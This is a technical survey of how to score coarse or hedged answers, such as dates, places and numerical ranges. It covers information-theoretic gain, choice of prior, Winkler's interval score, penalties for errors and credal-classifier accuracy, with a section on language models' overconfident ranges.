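Surprise and divergence no longer match when an answer is hedged. "Probably 1962" rules out no years, so its surprise, −log P(A), is zero bits if the evaluator keeps the hedge. If the evaluator drops the hedge, the surprise is 9.97 bits, the same as for a plain "1962". Divergence can fall between these values. If a listener starts with 1,000 equally likely years, then gives 1962 a probability of 0.65 and spreads the rest evenly over the other years, the divergence is 5.54 bits.

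Divergence doesn't always add up, however. Suppose one clue moves a listener from 50% to 90% confidence in an answer and a second, contrary clue moves them back to 50%. Both steps have a positive divergence (0.53 and 0.74 bits), although the listener ends up where they started. The two changes in entropy cancel out. Deweese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, raised this objection to divergence, which neuroscientists commonly used to measure the information in a nerve cell's response. They proved that the only alternative that adds up over successive observations is the difference of entropies, which the encyclopedia entry *State-dependent information* calls specific information. The objection doesn't apply to answers taken as true, because such answers never bring back a possibility that an earlier one excluded. The bits for the decade and the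 further bits for the year therefore always sum to the bits for naming the year directly.

The respondent's reasons for choosing a coarse answer can also carry information. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which someone rolls a fair die and reports either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6", tossing a coin when both are true. In 6,000 rolls they would say "1, 2, 3 or 4" about 3,000 times, about 2,000 of them after a 1 or a 2 and 1,000 after a 3 or a 4. A listener who considers only that the report is true will think all four numbers equally likely, but 1 and 2 are each twice as likely as 3 or 4. The answer's content alone conveys 0.58 bits, while a listener who also knows how the respondent chooses between the reports gains 0.67 bits.

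Taking the answer at face value is right if the chance of hearing it is the same for every exact answer it covers. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, and Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* uses it to explain the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show host opens a door that he knows has no prize behind it. A respondent who chooses how precise to be without regard to the date satisfies the condition. It fails for someone who would remember a Christmas birthday but forgets other days, because "December 1962" from that person is evidence that the day wasn't the 25th. An evaluator who wants to grade only what an answer asserts can ignore such evidence and use −log P(A).

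### A gain between 0 and 1

Bits are awkward to report because the maximum depends on the question. Ellinger and Groh divide the bits that an answer conveys by the bits that the finest answer would convey. Their normalised gain for an answer at level ℓ is

G(ℓ) = log(Ω_prior/Ω(ℓ)) / log(Ω_prior/Ω*),

where Ω_prior is the uncertainty before the answer, Ω(ℓ) is the uncertainty that remains at that level, and Ω* is the uncertainty at the finest level. For dates, uncertainty is a length of time in years. The prior is 1,000 years, a year leaves 1, and a day leaves 1/365. "1962" therefore earns log(1,000)/log(365,000), which is 0.54. The base of the logarithm cancels out.

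The table gives the values for the running example, along with what they would be if the prior were only 200 years.

| Answer | Years left open | Gain, 1,000-year prior | Gain, 200-year prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1962 | 1/365 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| March 1962 | 1/12 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 1962 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| the 1960s | 10 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| the 20th century | 100 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

These values are for true answers, before any deduction for errors. "The early 1960s" counts as a third of a decade and earns 0.45, and adding it doesn't change the other values. Unlike GRANOLA QA, this method doesn't require choosing a λ. The length of the prior plays part of the same role, but it has a meaning that people can argue about.

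Places have no natural width, so Ellinger and Groh use the 1,092 cities in their dataset as the answer space. They take the geometric mean of the number of cities at each level, which leaves 306.81 possible cities for a continent, 32.00 for a country and 4.18 for a region. The gains are 0.18 for a continent, 0.51 for a country, 0.80 for a region and 1 for a city. Anything more specific than a city, such as a hospital, also has a gain of 1, because that detail is rarely in the data.

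The geometric mean suits a logarithmic score because it amounts to averaging the bits. The average must also give large places more weight, because a plain average over six or seven continents could not exceed 182 cities. With the average, an answer that names a country scores 0.51 whether that country has 150 of the cities or only one. If each country had its own count, those two answers would score 0.28 and 1.

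Normalising hides differences in the amount of information when an evaluator combines dates with places. A year scores 0.54 and a country 0.51, so they look about equally informative, but the year conveys 9.97 bits and the country 5.09. The gap arises because there are 365,000 possible days and only 1,092 possible cities. The normalised gain suits an evaluator who wants each question to count equally, while adding up the bits suits one who wants to measure total information.

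### How wide the prior should be

Narrowing the prior from 1,000 years to 200 reduces the information conveyed by naming the century from 3.32 bits to 1, because the century now leaves half of the possibilities open instead of a tenth. That is a loss of about 70%, compared with about 23% for naming the exact year. If the prior covered only the 20th century, answering "the 20th century" would convey no information.

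A wider prior favors vague answers and can change which answer has the highest expected gain. In the running example, the year has a higher expected gain than the decade with a prior of 200 years (0.31 against 0.24) and with one of 1,000 years (0.35 against 0.32). Beyond about 4,000 years, the decade overtakes it. Widening the prior adds the same number of bits to every true answer, and a respondent who gives the safer answer earns those extra bits more often. An evaluator who chooses a wide prior as a precaution therefore encourages vague answers.

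Ellinger and Groh describe the 1,000-year window as a decision to count an answer a millennium wide as no information. It doesn't match the range of their data, which include people from antiquity as well as modern times. The window is reasonable for a mixed list of historical figures, but it would be far too wide for a test about living athletes.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory suggests a more principled way to set the width. Besides the absolute measure, they define the information that a statement h adds for someone who already knows e as −log P(h given e). If e is whatever the question itself reveals, an answer that says nothing more adds zero bits. The question "When was the film star born?" already rules out the Middle Ages, so the prior should cover only the dates that remain plausible to someone who has read the question and knows nothing else about the person.

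It is hard to decide how much the question reveals, since a name alone can suggest a country and a period. A prior that accounted for this would give little credit to the lucky coarse guesses that worried Yona and colleagues, but the evaluator would have to estimate a separate prior for every question.

### Equal probabilities or frequencies from the data

An evaluator also has to decide how to distribute probability within the answer space. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that their uniform prior overlooks contextual differences in the value of information. For places, they take the list of cities from the data but give each city the same weight, so a capital where dozens of the people died counts as much as a village where one person was born.

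Carnap and Bar-Hillel discuss a general version of this choice. Giving every complete description of the world the same probability simplifies the calculations and, they say, looks plausible to "untrained common sense", but it rules out learning about new cases from observed ones. Learning that 99 singers on a list were all born in the 20th century would not change the probability that the hundredth was too. They therefore require that a prior for ordinary scientific use let each observed case raise the probability of another like it, and they reserve equal weights for situations in which experience matters little.

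A data-based prior sets P(A) to the share of people for whom the answer would be true. Suppose that half of the people in a test were born in the 20th century and 2% in the 13th. A uniform prior over 1,000 years gives either century 3.32 bits when it is right. The data-based prior gives "the 20th century" 1 bit and "the 13th century" 5.64 bits.

The uniform prior rewards only narrowness, so it gives credit for answers that require no knowledge of the person. A respondent who always says "the 20th century" would average 1.66 bits per question. With the data-based prior, the same respondent would average 0.5 bits, and no respondent who repeats one answer could average more than 0.53 bits, because that is the maximum of −P log₂ P.

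But a data-based prior can reward a respondent for saying something it doesn't believe. Suppose the respondent is 80% sure that someone was born in the 20th century and gives the 13th century the other 20%. If a true answer scores the number of bits it conveys and a false one scores zero, "the 20th century" has an expected score of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 bits, and "the 13th century" has 0.2 × 5.64 = 1.13 bits, so the respondent does better by naming the less likely century. With the uniform prior, both centuries are worth the same number of bits, so it does best to name the more likely one.

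Frequencies also depend on the sample. If no one in the data was born in the 11th century, the answer "11th century" has a probability of zero and would convey infinitely many bits the first time it was true, so the evaluator has to reserve some probability for answers that haven't yet appeared. Adding more medieval people to the test would change the credit for every century, even for responses already graded. A uniform prior with a stated width avoids both problems and is easier for others to reproduce. Scoring the same responses again with frequencies from a separate dataset would show how much of a respondent's total comes from answers that were easy to predict.

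## Scoring numerical ranges by their width

Someone who doesn't know a number exactly can give a range of any width, such as "1955–1965" or "60 to 80 million". When all values are equally likely beforehand, halving the width adds one bit of information wherever the range falls. Width is therefore the obvious basis for scoring a range, but an evaluator first has to choose how to measure width.

### Raw, relative and logarithmic width

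The raw width of a range from L to U is U − L. It works well for dates, but not for quantities of very different sizes. "60 to 80 million" is 10,000 times as wide as "6 to 8 thousand", though both seem about equally vague.

Relative width fixes this by dividing the raw width by the midpoint, which gives 0.29 for both ranges. But it cannot exceed 2 for positive quantities, so it hardly separates very vague answers. "10 to 1,000" has a relative width of 1.96, and "1 to 1,000,000" has one of almost exactly 2. Logarithmic width, log(U/L), separates them, giving the first a width of 2 and the second a width of 6 in base 10.

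Neither relative nor logarithmic width suits dates, because year zero is an arbitrary starting point. A ten-year range has a relative width of 0.005 around 1960 and 0.17 around AD 60, although it leaves ten years open in both cases. (Logarithmic width, log(U/L), is also different from log(U − L), the logarithm of the raw width, which determines how many bits a range conveys when all values are equally likely.)

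Some coarse answers have no usable width. "More than 50k" has no upper end, so its width is infinite unless the evaluator sets a maximum, and "around 100k" has no stated endpoints.

Like any measure of informativeness, width doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so it can't serve as a score by itself. Suppose the right answer is 1968 and a single year counts as a point with zero width. Scored by width alone, the false answer "1960" gets the best possible score, and the true answer "1900–2000" gets a poor one.

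Statisticians face the same problem when they compare methods for estimating an average. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) considers the case of only two measurements. The standard 95% interval, which is exact for normally distributed data, is 12.71 times as wide as the gap between them. A well-known alternative, the bias-corrected accelerated bootstrap, gives an interval only as wide as the gap itself, after a small adjustment. Judging by width alone would favor the second method, even though for normal data the true average lies between the two measurements only half the time.

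### One point for a hit, minus a charge for width

One fix is to give one point if the range contains the truth and subtract k points for each unit of width, but this can still encourage an unsure respondent to give a range of zero width.

Suppose the respondent's belief about the year follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, centred on its best guess. If it reports that guess plus or minus h years, its expected score is

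[2Φ(h/s) − 1] − 2kh,

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The bracket is the chance of a hit, and 2kh is the charge for a width of 2h. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

φ(h/s) = ks,

where φ is the standard normal density. But φ is never larger than 0.399. If ks is above that, no h satisfies the equation and any width at all lowers the expected score. With k = 0.1 per year, this happens to anyone whose s exceeds about 4 years.

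| Standard deviation s (years) | Best half-width h | Best width | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.66 | 3.3 | 90% |
| 2 | 2.35 | 4.7 | 76% |
| 3 | 2.27 | 4.5 | 55% |
| 3.5 | 1.79 | 3.6 | 39% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The best width rises to a maximum of 4.8 years when s is 2.4, then shrinks as the respondent becomes less sure. At s = 5, an honest 90% range is 16.4 years wide and has an expected score of −0.74, while naming a single point has an expected score of zero. With a smaller width penalty of k = 0.01, the best width still falls to zero, but only once s reaches about 40 years.

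A year is worth including only if its probability is higher than the penalty for including it. The respondent in the running example gives 1962 a probability of 0.65, so with a penalty of 0.1 points per year, it gains by naming that year. The other nine years of the 1960s share a probability of 0.25, or less than 0.03 each, so none of them is worth including. When someone's belief is spread so thinly that no year reaches 0.1, the best answer includes no years at all. Rice, Lumley and Szpiro (2008), in *Trading Bias for Precision*, show more generally that the best set contains exactly the values whose probability density exceeds a fixed threshold.

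Statisticians met this problem when they tried to derive confidence intervals from a single loss function. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, studied the interval for the average of normally distributed measurements with unknown spread. The usual loss was the interval's length minus a fixed reward for containing the true average. *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation* (Kabaila, 2012) recounts their finding that the interval with the lowest expected loss under a standard prior is very poor. The derivation above carries over, with Student's t distribution in place of the normal. When the measurements scatter widely enough, this interval has zero length, so a laboratory with very noisy data would report its average as if it were exact.

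Rice and colleagues say the paradox arises because the penalty for width can grow without limit while the reward for a hit cannot. Casella, Hwang and Robert's remedy was to cap the penalty. For example, a range w years wide could lose w/(w + 10) points, which is half a point for ten years and never more than one point. A respondent with s = 10 then does best with a range about 44 years wide, whereas under the fixed penalty of 0.1 points a year it would have done best to name a single point. However, the evaluator has to choose the constant, here 10, and the right value will differ between birthdays and the ages of rocks.

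Kabaila removed the paradox differently, by dividing the length by the true standard deviation of the measurements. This brings back the usual interval, but Kabaila advises against extending the method to other problems. He regards length and the chance that the interval contains the true value as very different criteria, and would rather set a minimum for that chance and make the interval as short as possible on average. An evaluator of coarse answers couldn't easily use his loss, since a question about one person's birthday has no known standard deviation to divide by.

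All these versions also take no account of how far a range misses the true value. If the truth is 1968, "1955–1965" and "1755–1765" get the same score. Rice and colleagues find this implausible for most scientific quantities, where getting closer to the true value is useful.

### Winkler's interval score

Robert Winkler's interval score, from 1972, charges for the distance of a miss. The evaluator asks for a range that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, so α is 0.1 for a 90% range. The score is

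(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the truth to the nearer end of the range),

and the distance is zero if the range contains the truth. Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, each year by which the range misses costs as much as 20 years of width.

With a true year of 1968, "1955–1965" is ten years wide and misses by three, so it scores 10 + 20 × 3 = 70. "1900–2000" scores 100 for its width alone. The single year "1960" has no width but misses by eight years, so it scores 160.

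To see which range a respondent should give, imagine moving the upper end U out by one year. This adds 1 to the width. If the truth lies above the range, it also saves 2/α. The move pays as long as

(2/α) × P(truth > U) > 1, or P(truth > U) > α/2.

The respondent should therefore stop raising the upper end of the range once the chance that the truth lies above it has fallen to α/2. The same argument applies at the lower end. The best range, which statisticians call the equal-tailed interval, runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile of the respondent's belief. For a 90% range, these are the 5th and 95th percentiles. Winkler's score is thus a proper score for these two quantiles.

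The best range doesn't shrink to a single point, because the penalty for a miss grows with its distance from the range. For a normal belief with standard deviation s, the best 90% range has a half-width of 1.645s, however large s is. Its expected score is about 4.1s, compared with about 16s for a single point.

Rice and colleagues derive an equivalent score differently. They add α times the half-width to the distance of the miss, which is Winkler's score multiplied by α/2. They interpret α as the reduction in expected miss that justifies one extra unit of half-width. Choosing 90% ranges, where α is 0.1, means accepting one extra year of half-width whenever it reduces the expected miss by more than a tenth of a year. An evaluator can therefore choose α by asking how much a miss harms the user, rather than by following the convention of 90% or 95%.

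#### Choosing the scale

Winkler's score depends on the units. Measuring the same answers in months instead of years multiplies every score by 12, and in an average over mixed questions, the scores for populations would far outweigh those for birthdays. For positive quantities, the evaluator can remove the dependence on units by replacing L, U and the truth with their logarithms. If the true population is 100 million, the range "60 to 80 million" then scores 0.29 for width plus 20 × 0.22 for the miss, or 4.75. The score is the same if the population is measured in thousands. The logarithmic version elicits the same two percentiles because logarithms preserve the order of values.

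In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) describe the whole family of scores that elicit these percentiles. They prove that Winkler's is essentially the only one that treats misses above and below the range alike and stays the same when the range and the truth shift by the same amount. Both properties seem right for dates, so the raw version is a good default for them.

### Ranges that no score can elicit

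A respondent with a lopsided belief might prefer to give the shortest range that has a 90% chance of being right. Suppose it knows that something happened after 1960, probably soon after, and the probability it assigns to later dates falls exponentially, with a mean delay of ten years. The shortest 90% range is 1960–1983. But the equal-tailed range, mid-1960 to 1990, has a better expected Winkler score (39.7 against 43.0, where lower is better), even though it is six years longer and leaves out the most likely months.

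Brehmer and Gneiting report that Askanazi and colleagues had pointed out this gap in 2018. Existing scores were designed for equal-tailed intervals, and it wasn't clear whether any score could reward people for reporting their shortest interval. Askanazi and colleagues listed the properties such a score should have, and Brehmer and Gneiting then proved that no such score exists in practically relevant settings.

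Their example, taken from earlier work and rescaled here to years, shows why. Belief A puts 90% of its probability evenly on 1900–1910 and the other 10% evenly on 1920–1950. Belief B spreads its 90% evenly over 1900–1920 and has the same 10% on 1920–1950. The shortest 90% range is 1900–1910 for A and 1900–1920 for B. Any mixture of the two beliefs, even one that is almost entirely A, also has 1900–1920 as its shortest 90% range, because 1900–1910 holds less than 90% of the mixture's probability.

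Suppose some score always gave the shortest range the best expected value. Then "1900–1910" would have a better expected score than "1900–1920" under A and a worse one under B. The difference between their expected scores changes smoothly as the mixture moves from A to B, so the two must be equal at some mixture in between. But "1900–1920" is the only shortest range for every mixture, so its expected score would have to be strictly better there. This is a contradiction, so no score can always give the shortest range the best expected value.

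The proof relies on beliefs with gaps or flat stretches, or on answers limited to whole numbers. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a score could work for smoother beliefs, such as mixtures of normal distributions. The problem does not arise when a belief is symmetric with a single peak, because the shortest and the equal-tailed ranges are then the same.

Whole-number answers cause a further difficulty because several ranges can have the same expected Winkler score. In another of their examples, someone guessing how many children a person has might give the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. For an 80% range, the answers "1–2", "0–2", "1–3" and "0–3" all have an expected score of 3. Two respondents with this belief could therefore follow the instructions equally well if one answered "1–2" and was right 80% of the time while the other answered "0–3" and was always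 right. When the answers are small whole numbers, a hit rate above the requested level is thus weak evidence of excessive caution.

An evaluator can also fix the range's width and let the respondent choose only its position, for example by asking for the most likely ten-year period. Giving one point if the range contains the true value is then a proper score, and Brehmer and Gneiting show that it is essentially the only one. Plain accuracy therefore works well here, although it always favours the vaguest answer when the respondent chooses the width.

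### Dividing the error by the width

Yaniv and Foster judge a range's error against the precision its width implies. Their normalised error is |t − m|/g, where t is the truth, m is the midpoint of the range (or the best guess, if the respondent gives one) and g is the width. In their example, the truth is 159, the number of United Nations members in 1987. The midpoint of "120–140" is off by about 1.5 times the range's width, while the midpoint of "130–132" is off by 14 times the width, so the second answer counts as much less accurate.

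Widening a range always reduces the normalised error, so the loss needs a second term that rises with the width. Yaniv and Foster add the two terms together, and their 1997 paper describes the second only as a monotone function of the width. The logarithm is a natural choice because it matches the measure of information. With a weight w, the loss is then

|t − m|/g + w ln g.

Lower values are better. The table compares this loss at w = 1 with Winkler's score for 90% ranges. The truth is again 1968.

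| Answer | Contains the truth? | Winkler's score | Error over width plus log width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1975 | yes | 30 | 3.67 |
| 1955–1965 | no | 70 | 3.10 |
| 1900–2000 | yes | 100 | 4.79 |
| 1958–1962 | no | 124 | 3.39 |
| 1960 | no | 160 | infinite |

The near miss "1958–1962" ranks below the true "1900–2000" under Winkler's score but above it under the loss with w = 1. Winkler's score does rank the near miss "1955–1965" above "1900–2000" in the table, and it would do the same for "1958–1962" if the evaluator asked for 80% ranges, where the penalty for a miss is ten times its distance. But the loss with w = 1 favors near misses much more strongly, ranking both even above "1945–1975".

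#### The best width

Write E for the absolute error that the respondent expects its best guess to have. Its expected loss is E/g + w ln g. The derivative with respect to g is −E/g² + w/g, which is zero when

g = E/w.

The best width is the expected error divided by the weight. At w = 1, someone who expects to be off by about ten years should give a range ten years wide. This fits the hypothesis in Yaniv and Foster's 1990 paper that people answer in decades when they expect to be off by about ten years and in centuries when they expect to be off by about a hundred. The best width is zero only if the respondent is certain, because dividing a positive expected error by a tiny width gives an enormous loss.

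Ranges chosen this way are much narrower than 90% ranges. For a normal belief, E is 0.80s, so at w = 1 the best range extends 0.40s on each side of the guess and contains the truth 31% of the time. A respondent who minimises the loss will therefore look badly overconfident to an evaluator who reads the ranges as 90% ranges. To get 90% ranges from a normal belief, the evaluator would have to lower w to about 0.24.

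At w = 0.24, a finer true answer can also do worse than a coarser one, which breaks the second of the tests for a score. The true range "1968–1978" has a loss of 1.05, while the wider "1958–1978" has a loss of 0.72 because its midpoint is exactly right. This cannot happen when w is 1 or more.

#### A range as a report of expected error

The loss makes more sense if the range stands for a whole probability distribution. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at m and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its density is

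f(t) = (1/2b) exp(−|t − m|/b),

where b is the average distance from the peak. The logarithmic score of a forecast is −ln f(t), the negative logarithm of the density that it gave to the truth. For the Laplace distribution this is

|t − m|/b + ln b + ln 2.

With b = g, this is the loss at w = 1 plus a constant. A respondent who says "1958–1962" therefore gets the same score as someone who reported a Laplace distribution centred on 1960 with an average error of four years. That forecast puts only 39% of its probability between 1958 and 1962, and 14% at least eight years away from 1960. It treats a true year of 1968 as unlikely but quite possible, so the near miss can score well. For other weights, the equivalent distribution has b = wg.

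The logarithmic score is proper, so the loss gives the respondent a reason to report its median and expected error honestly, but not to report a range that is likely to be true. Suppose a respondent knows that the year was either 1950 or 1970 and considers them equally likely. At w = 1, "1955–1965" has the lowest possible expected loss, 3.30, although the respondent knows it is false. "1950–1970" is certain to be true but has a higher expected loss, 3.50.

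Changing the units adds the same constant to the loss of every answer to a question, so it never changes which respondent did better. This makes the loss more practical than raw Winkler scores when a test mixes dates, distances and populations.

Rice and colleagues propose a related loss that squares the error before dividing. If r is the half-width, the loss is γr + (t − m)²/r, where γ sets the penalty for width. The best range is centered on the mean, and its half-width is the standard deviation divided by √γ. The width penalty is linear, as it was in the failed repair, but the range doesn't collapse because narrowing it increases the loss from any given error. Setting γ to about 0.37 gives 90% ranges for a normal belief. Squaring makes the loss more sensitive to a few very large errors, which could dominate an average over questions.

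### Ranges given by language models

Language models can give ranges when asked, but the stated probability may be far from the actual hit rate. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested this on estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The reference answers are powers of ten (10¹³ for the pennies), so the widths and misses are measured on a logarithmic scale. The study used half of its 1,000 questions to adjust the ranges and half for testing.

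The main models were small, inexpensive ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On average, their 99% ranges contained the truth only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the truth 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. People make a similar mistake. Yaniv and Foster found that students' 95% ranges contained the truth 43% of the time.

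Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that a model draws on only part of its probability distribution each time it answers and ignores the tails, which would explain why the hit rate levels off. All these models are now old, so the hit rates may not apply to current ones.

They also tried two corrections. The first, conformal calibration, measures how far the truth fell outside the model's ranges on the first half of the questions, then moves both ends of every new range outward by the amount that would have met the target on that half. The second builds a range from the probabilities the model assigned to different whole-number answers. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini.

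| Requested level | Hit rate, asked directly | Hit rate, from probabilities | Winkler, asked directly | Winkler, from probabilities | Winkler, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.92 | 33.32 | 20.78 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.58 | 52.70 | 42.68 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.57 | 191.03 | 108.98 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because a miss by one power of ten adds 20 points at the 90% level and 200 at the 99% level. The scores therefore rise steeply down the table, even though the hit rates from asking directly barely change.

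Conformal calibration brought all the models' hit rates close to the requested levels. It also improved the Winkler scores, because the original ranges were so narrow that the extra width added less to the scores than the avoided misses would have. However, the method widens every range by the same amount, so it can't widen ranges more for the questions a model answers less accurately, and it relies on the new questions resembling the old ones.

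The ranges built from probabilities show why an evaluator shouldn't rely on the hit rate alone. At the 90% level, they raised the hit rate from 63% to 85%, much closer to the target, but the Winkler score got worse because the extra width outweighed the gain in hits.

*FinBench* (2026) also uses Winkler's score to grade the 80% ranges that language-model agents forecast for financial returns, so a very wide range and a narrow one that misses the actual return both lose points.

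## Combining accuracy and informativeness in one score

Winkler's score combines accuracy and width in one number, but it only works for numerical ranges. To score answers such as "1962" or "Bavaria", an evaluator needs a utility, which is a rule that sets the score for a true answer at each grain, the penalty for a false answer and the score for "I don't know".

The table applies four utilities to the running example. The first two use GRANOLA QA's level weights, with λ at 0.25 and at 0.5. The other two use the normalised gain with a thousand-year prior, first without a penalty and then with Ellinger and Groh's 1-point penalty for a wrong answer. The entries are expected scores, based on the respondent's own probabilities.

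| Answer | Probability | Level weights, λ = 0.25 | Level weights, λ = 0.5 | Gain, no penalty | Gain, −1 for an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1962 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | −0.900 |
| March 1962 | 0.15 | 0.117 | 0.091 | 0.110 | −0.740 |
| 1962 | 0.65 | 0.394 | 0.239 | 0.351 | 0.001 |
| the 1960s | 0.90 | 0.425 | 0.201 | 0.324 | 0.224 |
| the 20th century | 0.99 | 0.364 | 0.134 | 0.178 | 0.168 |
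| I don't know | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rules avoid the failures of exact match and plain accuracy, since none of them gives the day or the century the highest score. But the best answer depends on the rule. The decade scores highest with λ = 0.25 and with the penalty, while the year scores highest with λ = 0.5 and with the unpenalised gain. The respondent is the same in every column, so the results differ only because of how low each rule scores a wrong answer compared with a vague one.

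### Penalties for wrong answers

Without a penalty for errors, a guess has a higher expected score than abstaining unless it is vacuous or certainly false. If a true answer earns G and the respondent gives it a probability p, the expected score is pG, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A respondent who has never heard of the woman can pick one of the ten centuries at random and expect 0.018 points. With a 1-point penalty for an error, the expected score of the same guess falls to −0.88.

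Ellinger and Groh introduced their penalty for this reason. A wrong answer can mislead someone, they argue, while a refusal can't.

The best grain then depends on the penalty, c. The expected score is 0.351 − 0.35c for the year, 0.324 − 0.10c for the decade and 0.178 − 0.01c for the century. The year is best when c is below about 0.11, the decade from there to 1.62, and the century from 1.62 to 17.8. Above 17.8, the respondent should say nothing. A penalty of 1 is well inside the decade's range, so small changes to it wouldn't change the best grain.

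The penalty must also be in the same units as the reward. On the normalised scale, 1 point is the full credit for an exact date, which equals 18.48 bits. An evaluator who scores in bits and deducts 1 bit for an error has set c at only 0.054, which makes the year the best answer again.

The best level of coarseness also depends on how much the respondent knows. For each of four models, Ellinger and Groh looked for the single grain that gave the highest utility when applied to all of the model's dates. It was the century for LFM2.5-1.2B, the smallest model, and the year for the other three.

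### How sure a respondent needs to be

With a penalty, a respondent should answer only if it is confident enough. Its expected score is

pG − (1 − p)c,

and this is above zero when

p > c/(c + G).

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. With c = 1, it is 0.50 for a day, 0.58 for a month, 0.65 for a year, 0.74 for a decade and 0.85 for a century. The respondent in the running example is 65% sure of the year, so answering with the year barely breaks even.

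Vaguer answers need more confidence because they risk the same loss for a smaller gain. This requirement is easier to defend because, by the extension rule, a coarser answer is never less probable than a finer one it contains, so respondents should be at least as sure of an event's century as of its day.

It is less clear whether a false century should carry the same penalty as a false day. One argument for a larger penalty is that the century is further from the truth. "The 19th century" is wrong by more than 60 years, whereas "15 March 1962" is wrong by one day. On the other hand, people are more likely to act on an exact date. A biographer who is told "the 19th century" will probably look further before printing anything, but might print "15 March 1962" without checking. Ellinger and Groh apply the same penalty at every grain, and they list this as a limitation of their study because it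 ignores such differences in context.

Someone who thinks errors in precise answers do more harm can make the penalty proportional to the gain. If a false answer loses k times what it would have earned if true, the break-even confidence is k/(1 + k) at every grain, or 0.50 when k = 1. In the running example, this rule gives the decade 0.288, the century 0.176 and the year 0.162, so the decade still scores highest.

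Passing the break-even point only shows that an answer beats silence. Someone who is 55% sure of the day and 95% sure of the year would expect 0.10 points from the day and 0.46 from the year. To choose between two nested answers, the respondent needs the probability that the finer one is true if the coarser one is. The finer answer is better when

P(fine)/P(coarse) > (G_coarse + c)/(G_fine + c).

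For the step from decade to year, the right-hand side is 0.67 without a penalty and 0.88 with c = 1. The respondent's probability for 1962, given that the 1960s is right, is 0.65/0.90, or 0.72. This falls between the two values, so the penalty changes the respondent's best answer from the year to the decade.

### Charging for each possibility left open

These rules assume that the respondent picks from a ladder of nested answers. Suppose instead it can name any set of options, such as "1961 or 1962", and the evaluator gives 1 point if the set contains the truth and takes off k points for each option in it. Each option then adds its probability minus k to the expected score, so the respondent does best to include exactly the options with probability above k, as with a range penalized for its width.

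The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a score of this form in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), his first book. According to Olsson, in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, the book set out a research programme that rebuilt the theory of knowledge on decision theory, and Levi spent much of his career extending it. *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) describes truth and information as the two basic cognitive values in his work. As Dorst and Mandelkern write it, the expected value of accepting a set A is

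P(A) − q × s/n,

where n is the number of options and s is the number that A leaves open. The parameter q runs from 0 to 1 and measures boldness. The charge per option is therefore q/n.

Keeping q at or below 1 ensures that the empty set never beats every other answer, because the penalty for each option is at most 1/n and at least one of the n options must have a probability of 1/n or more. This avoids the problem with a linear penalty on ranges, where a zero-width range can score best. The limit also makes the rule cautious, since it favors including any option with a probability above 1/n. Latif has offers from four law schools, so the penalty for each school is at most 0.25. Harvard has a probability of 30%, so no allowed value of q makes "Yale" alone the best answer.

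At q = 1, a true answer earns the share of options it rules out, and a false one loses the share it leaves open. An answer such as "on Earth" therefore earns zero, and a false vague answer loses more than a false exact one. The break-even confidence is s/n, so an answer is worth giving if the respondent's confidence in it exceeds its probability of being right by chance. But the rule measures informativeness by shares, so, like 1 − P(A), it hardly distinguishes between levels of detail in a large answer space.

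Dorst and Mandelkern object that Levi's score can rank a contradiction above a sensible guess. If the question is only whether Latif will go to Yale, "yes" has an expected value of 0.38 − q/2, which is negative when q is above 0.76. A contradiction leaves no option open and scores zero. This objection is serious for a theory of how people rank guesses, but it matters less to an evaluator, who may well want a guess with a 38% chance on a yes-or-no question to score below silence.

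### Paying more than a coin toss

Engineers face the same problem with credal classifiers, programs that return a set of classes when the evidence doesn't single one out. For example, a diagnostic program might return three possible diseases. One common rule, discounted accuracy, gives a set of k classes 1/k points if it contains the right one and zero otherwise. People used the rule for years without a justification, until Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2011) derived it from a betting game in *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers*.

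In the game, the house awards 1 point for a correct single class and accepts no other bets. A classifier that can't decide between k classes may pick one at random, with any probabilities. The house may assume any true frequencies for the classes, including those worst for the classifier. If the classifier favours some classes, the truth might always be the one it picks least often. Picking all k equally often guarantees the highest average score, exactly 1/k, whatever the frequencies are. If both sides care only about averages, they should agree that a correct set of k classes is worth a guaranteed 1/k.

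Discounted accuracy never gives a respondent a reason to be vague. The expected score of a set A of k options is P(A)/k, the average probability of those options. This average can't be higher than the highest of those probabilities, so naming the single most probable option always scores at least as well in expectation.

Zaffalon and colleagues use two physicians to illustrate what discounted accuracy misses. One always lists all n possible diseases, and the other always names a single disease, chosen in effect at random. Discounted accuracy gives both an average score of 1/n. Yet the first physician seems to offer something more, because he "delivers what he promises".

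They explain the difference by risk aversion. With two equally likely options, a coin toss earns 1 point half the time and nothing the other half, while "A or B" earns half a point every time. The averages are equal, but a risk-averse person prefers the certain half point. To represent this preference, the evaluator passes the reward through a utility function that rises from 0 to 1 and flattens as it rises, so half a point has more than half the utility of a full point. The coin toss still has an average utility of 0.5, while the two-option answer now has more.

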